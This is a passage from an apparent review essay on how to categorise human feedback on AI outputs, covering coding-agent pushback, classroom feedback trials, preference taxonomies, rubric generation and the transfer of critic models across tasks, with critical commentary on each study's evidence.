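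Most of the 15,652 unresolved comments received no reply, and only 1,056 received one. The researchers read 470 of these discussions and sorted them into ten patterns:

| Developer's response | Discussions |
|---|---|
| Accepts the comment but doesn't mark it resolved | 114 |
| Says the code is like that on purpose | 112 |
| Says the comment is wrong | 67 |
| Disagrees or questions the reasoning | 39 |
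| Wants more discussion | 36 |
| Passes the work to an agent or a colleague | 31 |
| Puts it off until later | 25 |
| Accepts the drawback as a trade-off | 19 |
| Points out that the code already handles it | 12 |
| Dismisses the comment as worthless | 11 |

Only four discussions fitted none of the patterns. That is no surprise, because the researchers made the patterns from these same discussions.

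The largest group needs care in training, because treating every unresolved comment as bad would mislabel about a quarter of those in this sample. The sample includes only comments that received replies, so the error rate could differ for comments without replies.

The list for document-based answers includes "Factually wrong", which would suit the 67 incorrect comments and probably the 12 about problems that the code already handled. The list has no good category for comments on code that was written that way on purpose. For example, an agent might reasonably point out that an alert takes too long to disappear, without knowing that the team wanted it to stay. The nearest category is "I just disagree with it", which makes the developer's objection sound like a matter of taste. But only 11 of the 112 objections in this group were about developers' preferences. The others concerned the project's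 particular constraints or what the program was supposed to do.

### From the code editor to the command line

A taxonomy can also stop fitting when programmers change tools. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, studied 74,998 messages that developers sent to Cursor and GitHub Copilot inside their code editors, across 11,579 sessions. They considered an older scheme for code completion, where a tool suggests the next few lines, but judged that it didn't transfer well to conversation, so they made a new one with seven main categories and 20 subcategories. When two people applied it to 400 messages, their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.67 across the subcategories.

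The taxonomy covers everything developers want from a message, so only some of its categories are feedback. "Failure reporting" covers messages about broken code, "alignment correction" covers messages about code that runs but isn't what the developer meant, and "confirmation" covers messages such as "works".

Tang and colleagues left out agents that run from the command line, such as Claude Code, because developers give them larger tasks and intervene less often. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, then applied the taxonomy to 678 instructions given to Claude while it wrote a 21,000-line program. Of the 20 subcategories, 16 appeared in the project. Their frequencies differed considerably:

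| Developer's purpose | Editor chats | Command-line agent |
|---|---|---|
| Report a failure | 24.0% | 1.8% |
| – of which, paste an error log | 8.8% | 0% |
| Have the AI check code or results | 4.0% | 18.7% |
| Ask how the project works | 8.2% | 25.7% |
| Supply information | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Set limits on what the AI does | 6.1% | 5.2% |

The earlier study had found that developers leave diagnosis to the AI by describing symptoms and pasting in error messages. Leith found no support for this in the new data, probably because a command-line agent runs the tests itself and sees the error messages before the developer does. The new data did support the earlier finding that developers refine code gradually instead of specifying everything at the start. Requests to modify code outnumbered requests for new code by 6.0 to 1 in the new data, compared with 4.2 to 1 in the editor chats.

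Leith also added four subcategories. "Compliance correction" covers complaints about something the agent did or displayed, such as dropping links from a list it was meant to keep. The complaint about the pull request would belong here. "Session coordination" is for developers who have several sessions working on one project. The other two, version control and general design principles, would probably be useful for editor chats as well. A design principle is a standing rule for the whole program, such as having good test coverage, so it wouldn't attach naturally to any one line.

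Annotators could apply the extended taxonomy about as consistently as the original. Labels from two language models made by different companies agreed with a kappa of 0.81 on instructions that Leith hadn't used to develop the definitions. On a small sample of 55 instruction parts, a person's labels agreed with each model's at about 0.71.

All of this comes from a single, unusual codebase. The program reconstructs undocumented data formats from Apple's software, which could explain why the developer asked so many questions. Claude may also have made fewer mistakes than the older models in the editor study, leaving fewer failures to report. We therefore can't attribute all of the fall from 24% to 1.8% to the move from editor to command line.

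### Corrections, rejections and failure reports

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) has a broader sample. The dataset first appeared in April 2026, and by September it had almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public repositories. Debugging was the main purpose of 12% of prompts. Debugging isn't quite the same as reporting a failure, but the figure suggests that users of coding agents bring up failures more often than the 1.8% in Leith's project would imply.

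The researchers divide pushback into three types. In a correction, the user supplies missing information or redirects the agent. In a rejection, the user refuses or undoes the work without saying what to do instead. In a failure report, the user says the result doesn't work.

Corrections and rejections closely resemble two reactions found in general chat, objecting with a correction and objecting without one. Failure reports are the main addition for programming, because users can run a program and see it crash. A failure report may not include the cause, so a developer would handle it differently from a correction or a rejection.

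Two of the researchers labelled 90 prompts as one of these three types or as no pushback, and they agreed closely (kappa = 0.83). The model that labelled the full dataset was less reliable. It chose the right label for 67 of 100 prompts and correctly judged whether there was any pushback in 79.

That model detected pushback from Claude Code users after about 46% of prompts. Pushback doesn't necessarily mean the agent did something wrong, because "correction" includes cases where users change their minds, such as deciding partway through to skip the tests. Another model gave 87.5% of sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100, so frequent pushback seems compatible with completing the task. This success rate is probably too high, because the dataset can miss sessions in which users abandoned the agent's work. A team that wanted to train on pushback would need to separate changes of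 mind from mistakes.

Taxonomies also differ on whether a question counts as a complaint. For Baumann and colleagues, asking why the agent used a list is a normal part of the work, whereas Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted requests for clarification in general chat as negative feedback. Combining counts from the two schemes would therefore mix different definitions of dissatisfaction.

### Does the type of feedback change what happens next?

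A category can describe comments well without making them more useful. Studies in programming courses can test usefulness, although in these studies a model gives feedback to a student.

*The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of feedback in an online web development course. Students who submitted incorrect code saw the usual error logs, and some also saw feedback from GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned the type of feedback for each student on each assignment. They analysed 3,153 cases in which a student solved an assignment within 30 minutes. The percentages below are calculated from their statistical models.

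| Feedback | What it contained | Time to solve, compared with no AI feedback | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Up to three problems, each with a fix and a reason | 11% less | 16% fewer |
| Single-issue | One problem, with a fix and a reason | 19% less | 9% fewer |
| Diagnostic | Up to three problems, with their location and effect but no fix | 18% less | 18% fewer |

The type of feedback somewhat affected how efficiently students worked, but no type affected whether they solved the assignment. Solution rates were high in every group, so there was little room for improvement. The study also didn't measure what students learned, and a student who applies a suggested fix quickly may not understand it.

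*It's Complicated* (2026), an October study of a live programming course, also found no clear link between single-issue or diagnostic feedback and whether students eventually solved a task. The effects on speed were less consistent than in the earlier trial, and in one period of the course, students who received diagnostic feedback solved tasks more slowly than those who received none.

By contrast, *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026) found that the odds of eventually reaching a correct solution were 2.3 times as high for students who received feedback in ordinary language as for those without AI feedback. Test-case feedback had no reliable advantage. The difference between types is larger than in the other two studies, but it is weaker evidence of cause and effect because students received feedback only under certain conditions, so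 those who got it may have differed from those who didn't.

The best type of feedback can also depend on what the model knows. Part of the web development course covered technology released after GPT-4o's training data ended. On that part, diagnostic feedback worked best, probably because the model could still spot many errors but sometimes suggested outdated fixes. Students rated only 45 pieces of feedback, 31 as poor, and the researchers found that 12 of those 31 suggested fixes for an older version of the technology. "Suggests a fix" could therefore be a merit on material the model knows and a fault on newer material, even with the same model, course and students.

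## Can one set of categories, or one critic model, serve many tasks?

One set of categories can describe comments on almost any task, but only if the categories are vague about what went wrong. Criteria written for a particular task or case often help a model judge better, though people must write or check at least some of them. A critic model can fail on a new task even when its categories still apply. In one experiment, a critic trained on translation errors was useless for picture captions until researchers retrained it, using the same list of errors. A shared list with additions for each task is a sensible compromise, but there is little direct evidence for it.

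### Describing any comment

The broadest claim of generality comes from Borges, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Let Me Teach You*. Their framework, FELT (feedback, errors, learner, task), draws on a review of 15 influential models of feedback in education, with a language model taking the place of the student. It divides the content of a comment into four areas: how the learner did, what a good answer looks like, what to do next time, and background such as an explanation of the task. Ten further dimensions describe the form of the comment:

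| Dimension | What it records |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Whether the comment is about a word, a sentence or the whole answer |
| Applicability of instructions | Whether it contains instructions that the model can use |
| Answer coverage | How much of the answer it takes into account |
| Target coverage | How much of the ideal answer it takes into account |
| Criteria | Whether it judges the answer overall, on particular qualities such as fluency, or not at all |
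| Information novelty | How much of it is new to the model |
| Purpose | Whether it aims to improve the answer or clarify the task |
| Style | Whether the language is simple or technical |
| Valence | Whether it is praise or criticism |
| Mode | Whether it uses text alone or also, say, images |

Borges and colleagues call the FELT taxonomy "general and transferable across domains". That is plausible for the form of a comment, but comments with the same form can be about very different problems. A programmer might write "this function expects pounds, not pence", a counsellor "you gave advice before she'd finished explaining", and a teacher "you told him the answer". FELT would describe these comments almost identically, as specific criticisms of what the model did, with no instructions, even though the developer would have to fix three unrelated problems.

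They differ in their "criteria", which each user of FELT fills in. A list of reasons such as "too wordy" and "factually wrong" therefore complements FELT by supplying the details for the one of its ten dimensions that is most likely to change between tasks.

Borges and colleagues conjecture that all ten dimensions affect how models respond to feedback, but acknowledge that experiments haven't confirmed this. For several dimensions, they cite earlier studies of prompting in which step-by-step instructions, worked examples or a change of linguistic style affected a model's performance. Those studies mostly varied what people told a model before it answered, so they are only indirect evidence about criticism of a finished answer.

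### Twenty-one reasons for preferring an answer

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, looked for a general list of what people care about. They started with 33,000 votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) and kept 18,319 English comparisons with a single question and a clear winner. GPT-4o inferred why each voter had preferred the winning answer, which produced 4,469 different preferences. It then merged similar ones into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that applied to at least 1% of comparisons. The most common were clarity (48%), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%), conciseness (15%) and relevance (15%). Most comparisons fell under two categories.

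The main result is that these 21 categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences, but it isn't clear what the 89% measures. In one passage it is a share of the 4,469 preferences, but the counts listed for the 21 categories add up to only 2,752, or 62%. In another it is a share of the dataset. Neither share would measure how much individuals differ.

The researchers also showed 50 people 20 comparisons each and asked why most people would prefer the winning answer. Participants could tick several of five suggested reasons, or "other reason(s)". More than 70% of the time, they ticked the reason GPT-4o had inferred. They ticked "other reason(s)" 8.35% of the time, and Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude from this that the categories cover over 90% of real preferences.

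That conclusion is too generous. The participants were guessing at other people's reasons, and GPT-4o had written one of the suggestions specifically for the comparison they were shown. People may accept a plausible reason they would never have offered on their own. A better test of coverage would collect people's own reasons and try to sort them into the categories.

The 1% rule is a bigger problem for therapy and tutoring, because psychology accounted for only 3.1% of the comparisons and education for 2.6%. A reason that came up only in conversations about psychology would have needed to appear in about a third of them to reach 1% overall. "Gives advice too early" could be a common complaint there and still be left out. The list also couldn't include complaints about forgetting earlier parts of a conversation, because each conversation had only one question.

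Even the surviving categories change in meaning or importance with the topic. In conversations about computing, "concise" often meant short code, and humour hardly mattered. In the arts and humanities, humour and originality mattered more than average. A shared category may therefore need a separate definition, or at least separate examples, for each task.

The categories were moderately useful for choosing training data. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained two small models separately on each category's pairs, producing 42 models. Of these, 14 became significantly better at the quality they were trained for and three became worse. Training for conciseness shortened one model's answers by about 60%, but training for clarity and for following instructions each made a model worse. The researchers suggest that this training suits style better than accuracy. Some categories had few examples.

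### Criteria for one task

The opposite approach is to start with the rules that people already use for a task. *LLMCRIT* (Yuan, Liu and Gallé, 2024) took these rules from an academic writing website, Google's Python style guide, and the rules and advice for a Reddit forum where people post story ideas. A language model turned them into 11 criteria for paper introductions, 47 for Python code and 25 for Reddit posts. Some of these have no obvious place on a general list, such as the Python criterion about choosing the right built-in error type and the Reddit criterion that forbids disguised advertising.

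The researchers asked models for feedback on 100 texts per task, with and without these criteria. They then counted how many criteria the feedback addressed with helpful criticism or suggestions, totaled across the 100 texts. Adding the criteria raised this total for every model on every task. For GPT-4, it rose from 542 to 983 on introductions, from 589 to 1,267 on Reddit posts and from 481 to 1,494 on code.

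Some of this improvement was almost guaranteed, because the count favored criticism that matched the list, which gave models that had the list an advantage. The criteria also made models more critical but did not reliably improve their criticism. For most models other than GPT-4, the share of criticisms judged helpful fell slightly.

This is good evidence that a checklist makes feedback more thorough, but weaker evidence that the checklist has to be specific to the task, because Yuan and colleagues compared their criteria only with having no criteria. A general list, or the Python list applied to Reddit posts, would have been a more informative comparison.

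### Criteria for one case

*SPRI* (Zhan, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) did compare its method with general criteria. In this method, one model writes principles specific to each request. A critic model scores the principles from 1 to 5, and the first model revises them until they score at least 4, for up to four rounds. The principles can then guide an answer or serve as a rubric for grading one.

The researchers tested the rubrics on 2,780 graded answers from a benchmark in which people had written a separate rubric for each case. The table shows how closely models' grades correlated with people's. The averages are calculated from the published results for four judges.

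| Rubric given to the judge | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-70B | Average of four judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a request for a score from 1 to 5 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| General (helpfulness, accuracy, depth and so on) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Generated for each case, with three human-written examples | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Generated for each case, without examples | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Written by people for each case | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
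| One unrelated principle | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The generated rubrics beat the general one on average, but by only a little over a third as much as human-written rubrics did. Zhan and colleagues call the generated and human-written rubrics "on par" in their introduction, which these numbers don't support. They also describe the method as robust to the choice of examples, but without the three human-written examples for each type of task, the generated rubrics were no better than the general one. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from a small amount of human work.

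The last row shows that judges given an unrelated principle were much less accurate than judges given no rubric. Accuracy fell most for the two judges that were otherwise the most accurate, presumably because they followed the principle more closely. A mismatched taxonomy would rarely be this irrelevant, but the result fits the earlier finding that failure categories from the wrong domain can mislead an automated search.

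Zhan and colleagues also tested the method on 30 Reddit posts from people seeking emotional support. GPT-4 scored how well each reply followed principles written by psychologists. Averaged over four models, replies scored 7.6 out of 10 with a plain prompt, 8.0 with generated principles and 8.4 with the psychologists' own. Replies guided by the generated principles scored higher for empathy (4.7 out of 5, against 4.3), but that isn't clearly an advantage, since some clinicians consider a model's expressions of empathy deceptive.

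A more cautious method chooses which parts of a fixed list to use, without inventing new categories. *Rubric-as-Experts* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this with MQM, the standard list of translation errors. One small classifier first sets aside translations that are probably correct. For the rest, another classifier chooses up to three of MQM's seven main categories. The judge starts with a short list of error types from those categories and gets a longer one only if the translation seems to need it.

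The results for Chinese-to-English translation show why giving a judge the whole list can backfire. All the figures are for the same model, Qwen3-8B:

| What the judge received | Share of marked words that were errors | Share of errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detailed list | 18% | 54% | 27.2 |
| A short fixed list | 15% | 66% | 24.2 |
| The comprehensive fixed list | 11% | 77% | 19.1 |
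| A selection for each case | 22% | 70% | 33.8 |

With the comprehensive list, the judge found more errors but also marked far more correct words as errors. In one example, a translator had turned "Chinese and Western" cultural backgrounds into "the Midwest". Using this list, the judge found every faulty word in the sentence, but more than two-thirds of the words it marked were correct. A long list seems to encourage a model to find something for every category, which matters for any general taxonomy that grows by adding categories for each new task.

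The selection method had an advantage over the fixed lists because its classifiers were trained on translations in which people had already marked the errors. When the model chose its own error types without this training, F1 was 29.9 for Chinese to English, and using a list gave no improvement for English to German. Even the best version was wrong about nearly four-fifths of the words it marked.

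### What specific criteria cost

Criteria written for individual conversations make results harder to compare. If a tutor meets six of the eight criteria for one conversation and a counsellor meets four of the five for another, their scores of 75% and 80% don't show which is better. Choosing criteria from a fixed list keeps the category names consistent, but makes a count of zero ambiguous. If a report lists no punctuation errors, the punctuation may have been perfect, or nobody may have asked the judge to check it.

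Generated criteria can also be wrong, and checking them takes time. In the work on introductions, code and Reddit posts, two researchers spent about ten seconds on each criterion, mainly to remove duplicates. That is manageable for 83 criteria, but at that rate, checking five new criteria for each of 100,000 conversations would take almost 1,400 hours. Ten seconds is also too short to judge whether a criterion about suicide risk is sound.

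In SPRI, Zhan and colleagues used a model, Prometheus 2, to do the checking instead. When other researchers tried Prometheus 2 on tutoring, its scores mostly correlated negatively with human labels. That doesn't show it is bad at approving principles, but a team would want to test it on the new task before relying on it.

More human work doesn't always produce better criteria either. Yuan and colleagues spent about 44 hours preparing worked examples of feedback for their criteria. In 11 of 12 comparisons, models produced more helpful criticism with the criteria alone than with the examples added. This was partly because long examples distracted the models, and examples containing praise may have made them less critical.

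### Moving a critic to a new task

Along with a list of categories, a critic model learns what faults usually look like on its training task and how serious they are. Either can be misleading on another task.

An older experiment separates the critic from its categories unusually well. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Xu, Tuan and colleagues (2022) trained a small model, SEScore, to grade text by comparing it with a correct version. To make the training data, a program damaged ordinary sentences by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping words up to five times per sentence, imitating six types of translation error such as omissions and bad grammar. Each change lowered the sentence's score by one point, or by five if it altered the meaning.

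They then tried the translation critic on two other tasks and compared it with versions trained on damaged sentences from those tasks:

| New task | Correlation with human ratings, translation critic | Correlation after retraining for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Turning database entries into sentences | 0.396 | 0.399 |
| Captioning pictures | −0.04 | 0.78 |

The rows use different kinds of correlation, so only figures within the same row can be compared. The captioning result comes from only 11 systems, but a rise from nothing to 0.78 is still large. The researchers attribute the difference to how closely each task resembled translation.

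The retrained critics used the same penalties and the same method for creating errors. Only the sentences changed, and nobody had to rate them. The categories were therefore good enough for captions, at least for ranking systems, but the critic trained on translations was not. When a critic fails on a new task, its taxonomy may still work, and the team may only need new examples to train on.

More recent evidence comes from process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning. Developers usually train them on maths. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that existing process reward models performed poorly in other subjects, so they trained one on synthetic reasoning from many subjects.

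To test the new critic, they had a language model answer each question several times. The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote, which picks the most common one. A critic that ‌scores reasoning, called a process reward model, can improve on this by giving more weight to answers with better reasoning. On law questions, a critic trained on maths improved on the simple vote by 1.3%, and the new critic by 7.9%. Some of what the maths critic learned apparently transferred to law, but it helped much less than broader training did.

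These critics judge whether reasoning is correct, which is probably one of the easier things to define across subjects. Whether a counsellor gave advice too early depends more on context, so a critic that judges this might transfer even less well. However, the rubric learned from Bing chats worked fairly well on debugging, so a judge given written criteria may transfer better than one that learned its standards from examples.

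### A shared core with additions for each task

A layered taxonomy is meant to keep the useful parts of both approaches. It has a core set of categories shared by all tasks, a module for each task, and an "Other" category whose entries people read regularly. The table gives an untested example based on the criticisms described in earlier sections.

| Layer | Answers based on documents | Maths tutoring | Coding agents |
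|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Factually wrong; misunderstood me; ignored my instructions; too wordy | The same | The same |
| Module | Misrepresents the source | Misses the pupil's mistake; gives away the answer | Breaks code elsewhere; does something it wasn't asked to do |
| Changes of direction | None | "Directly answers my question" can be a fault | Depends on the project |
| Other | For example, a confusing table | For example, a hint that comes too late | For example, a misleading progress report |

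The module must be able to change the core as well as add to it. Otherwise, a tutor could lose a point for giving away the answer and regain it for answering directly.

The closest thing to a test of this design is Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*. Their judge follows a general guideline on what makes a good answer and how to write criteria, with extra guidance for particular domains. For each pair of answers, it first lists the important differences between them. It then writes criteria suited to those differences, gives each criterion a weight w, and compares the answers on it with a verdict v from −2 to 2:

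score = sum of (w × v) ÷ sum of w

Suppose tutor A gives a hint and tutor B gives the answer. The judge might rate A much better at leaving the work to the pupil (w = 3, v = 2), the two equally accurate (w = 2, v = 0) and B slightly briefer (w = 1, v = −1). The score is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83 in favour of A. The judge then repeats the comparison with the replies in the opposite order, and records a tie if the two results conflict.

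Jia and colleagues improved the general guideline by automated trial and error. A model proposed additions, deletions and changes, and the researchers kept the versions that agreed best with human choices on about 2,000 pairs. For the domain guidance, people studied the judge's mistakes on a small set of votes and approved similar edits. The table shows the judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, and on votes by Chinese-speaking users of Chatbot Arena.

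| Version | RewardBench 2 | Chinese user votes |
|---|---|---|
| First draft of the general guideline | 85.4% | 74.6% |
| Criteria written before seeing the answers | 86.2% | 75.5% |
| No domain guidance | – | 80.9% |
| Full system | 90.7% | 82.3% |

Most of the improvement came from a better general guideline and from fitting the criteria to each pair. The domain guidance added 1.4 points on the Chinese votes, or about 17 of roughly 1,200 comparisons, which could partly be chance. Jia and colleagues saw no benefit from it on three other benchmarks, which mostly test qualities such as correctness, safety and following instructions, and they recommend it only where preferences are varied and subjective. A tailored list also added little to a general one in the earlier experiment with a software-repair agent.

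This modestly supports using a task module, and may understate its value. The Chinese votes cover more than 40 kinds of request, from medical questions to casual chat, so the "domain" was a mixture. A module for tutoring alone could matter more, because it could reverse a category that the core would get wrong.

The full system averaged 89.4% on four benchmarks, compared with 84.3% for the best conventional reward model. That model was much smaller, but when the system used a judge the same size as the conventional model it was compared with, it still led by about five points (82.6% against 77.6%), though it lost on two of the four benchmarks. The scoring may also favour this system. It called 20% of the Chinese pairs ties, so it could reach 82.3% only if ties were left out or earned some credit, and a model that always picks a winner rarely benefits from such scoring.

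A model trained with the system also did better, averaging 71.3 on five public tests, compared with 68.4 when trained with a conventional reward model. But the judge needed 128 large graphics processors, and scoring answers took 45% of the time in each training step. Experts also had to help write the domain guidance, which Jia and colleagues list as a limitation. A team that only wants to diagnose faults could use a layered list without most of these resources.

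Their study didn't include a reviewed "Other" category, and the evidence for using one is indirect. Leith added only four subcategories to adapt a taxonomy of editor chats to a command-line agent, which suggests that a few additions can be enough. A program such as SEEED could suggest groups of similar comments, but a person would still have to check them.

Reviewers should read a sample of comments from the broadest core categories as well as those in "Other", because annotators can put a new complaint in a vague category, as they might with the one about the forgotten vegetarian. If the same new complaint keeps appearing, reviewers can add a category for it to that task's module, or to the core if it appears on several tasks. They would then need to relabel some older comments, or the problem would seem to have started when the category was added.
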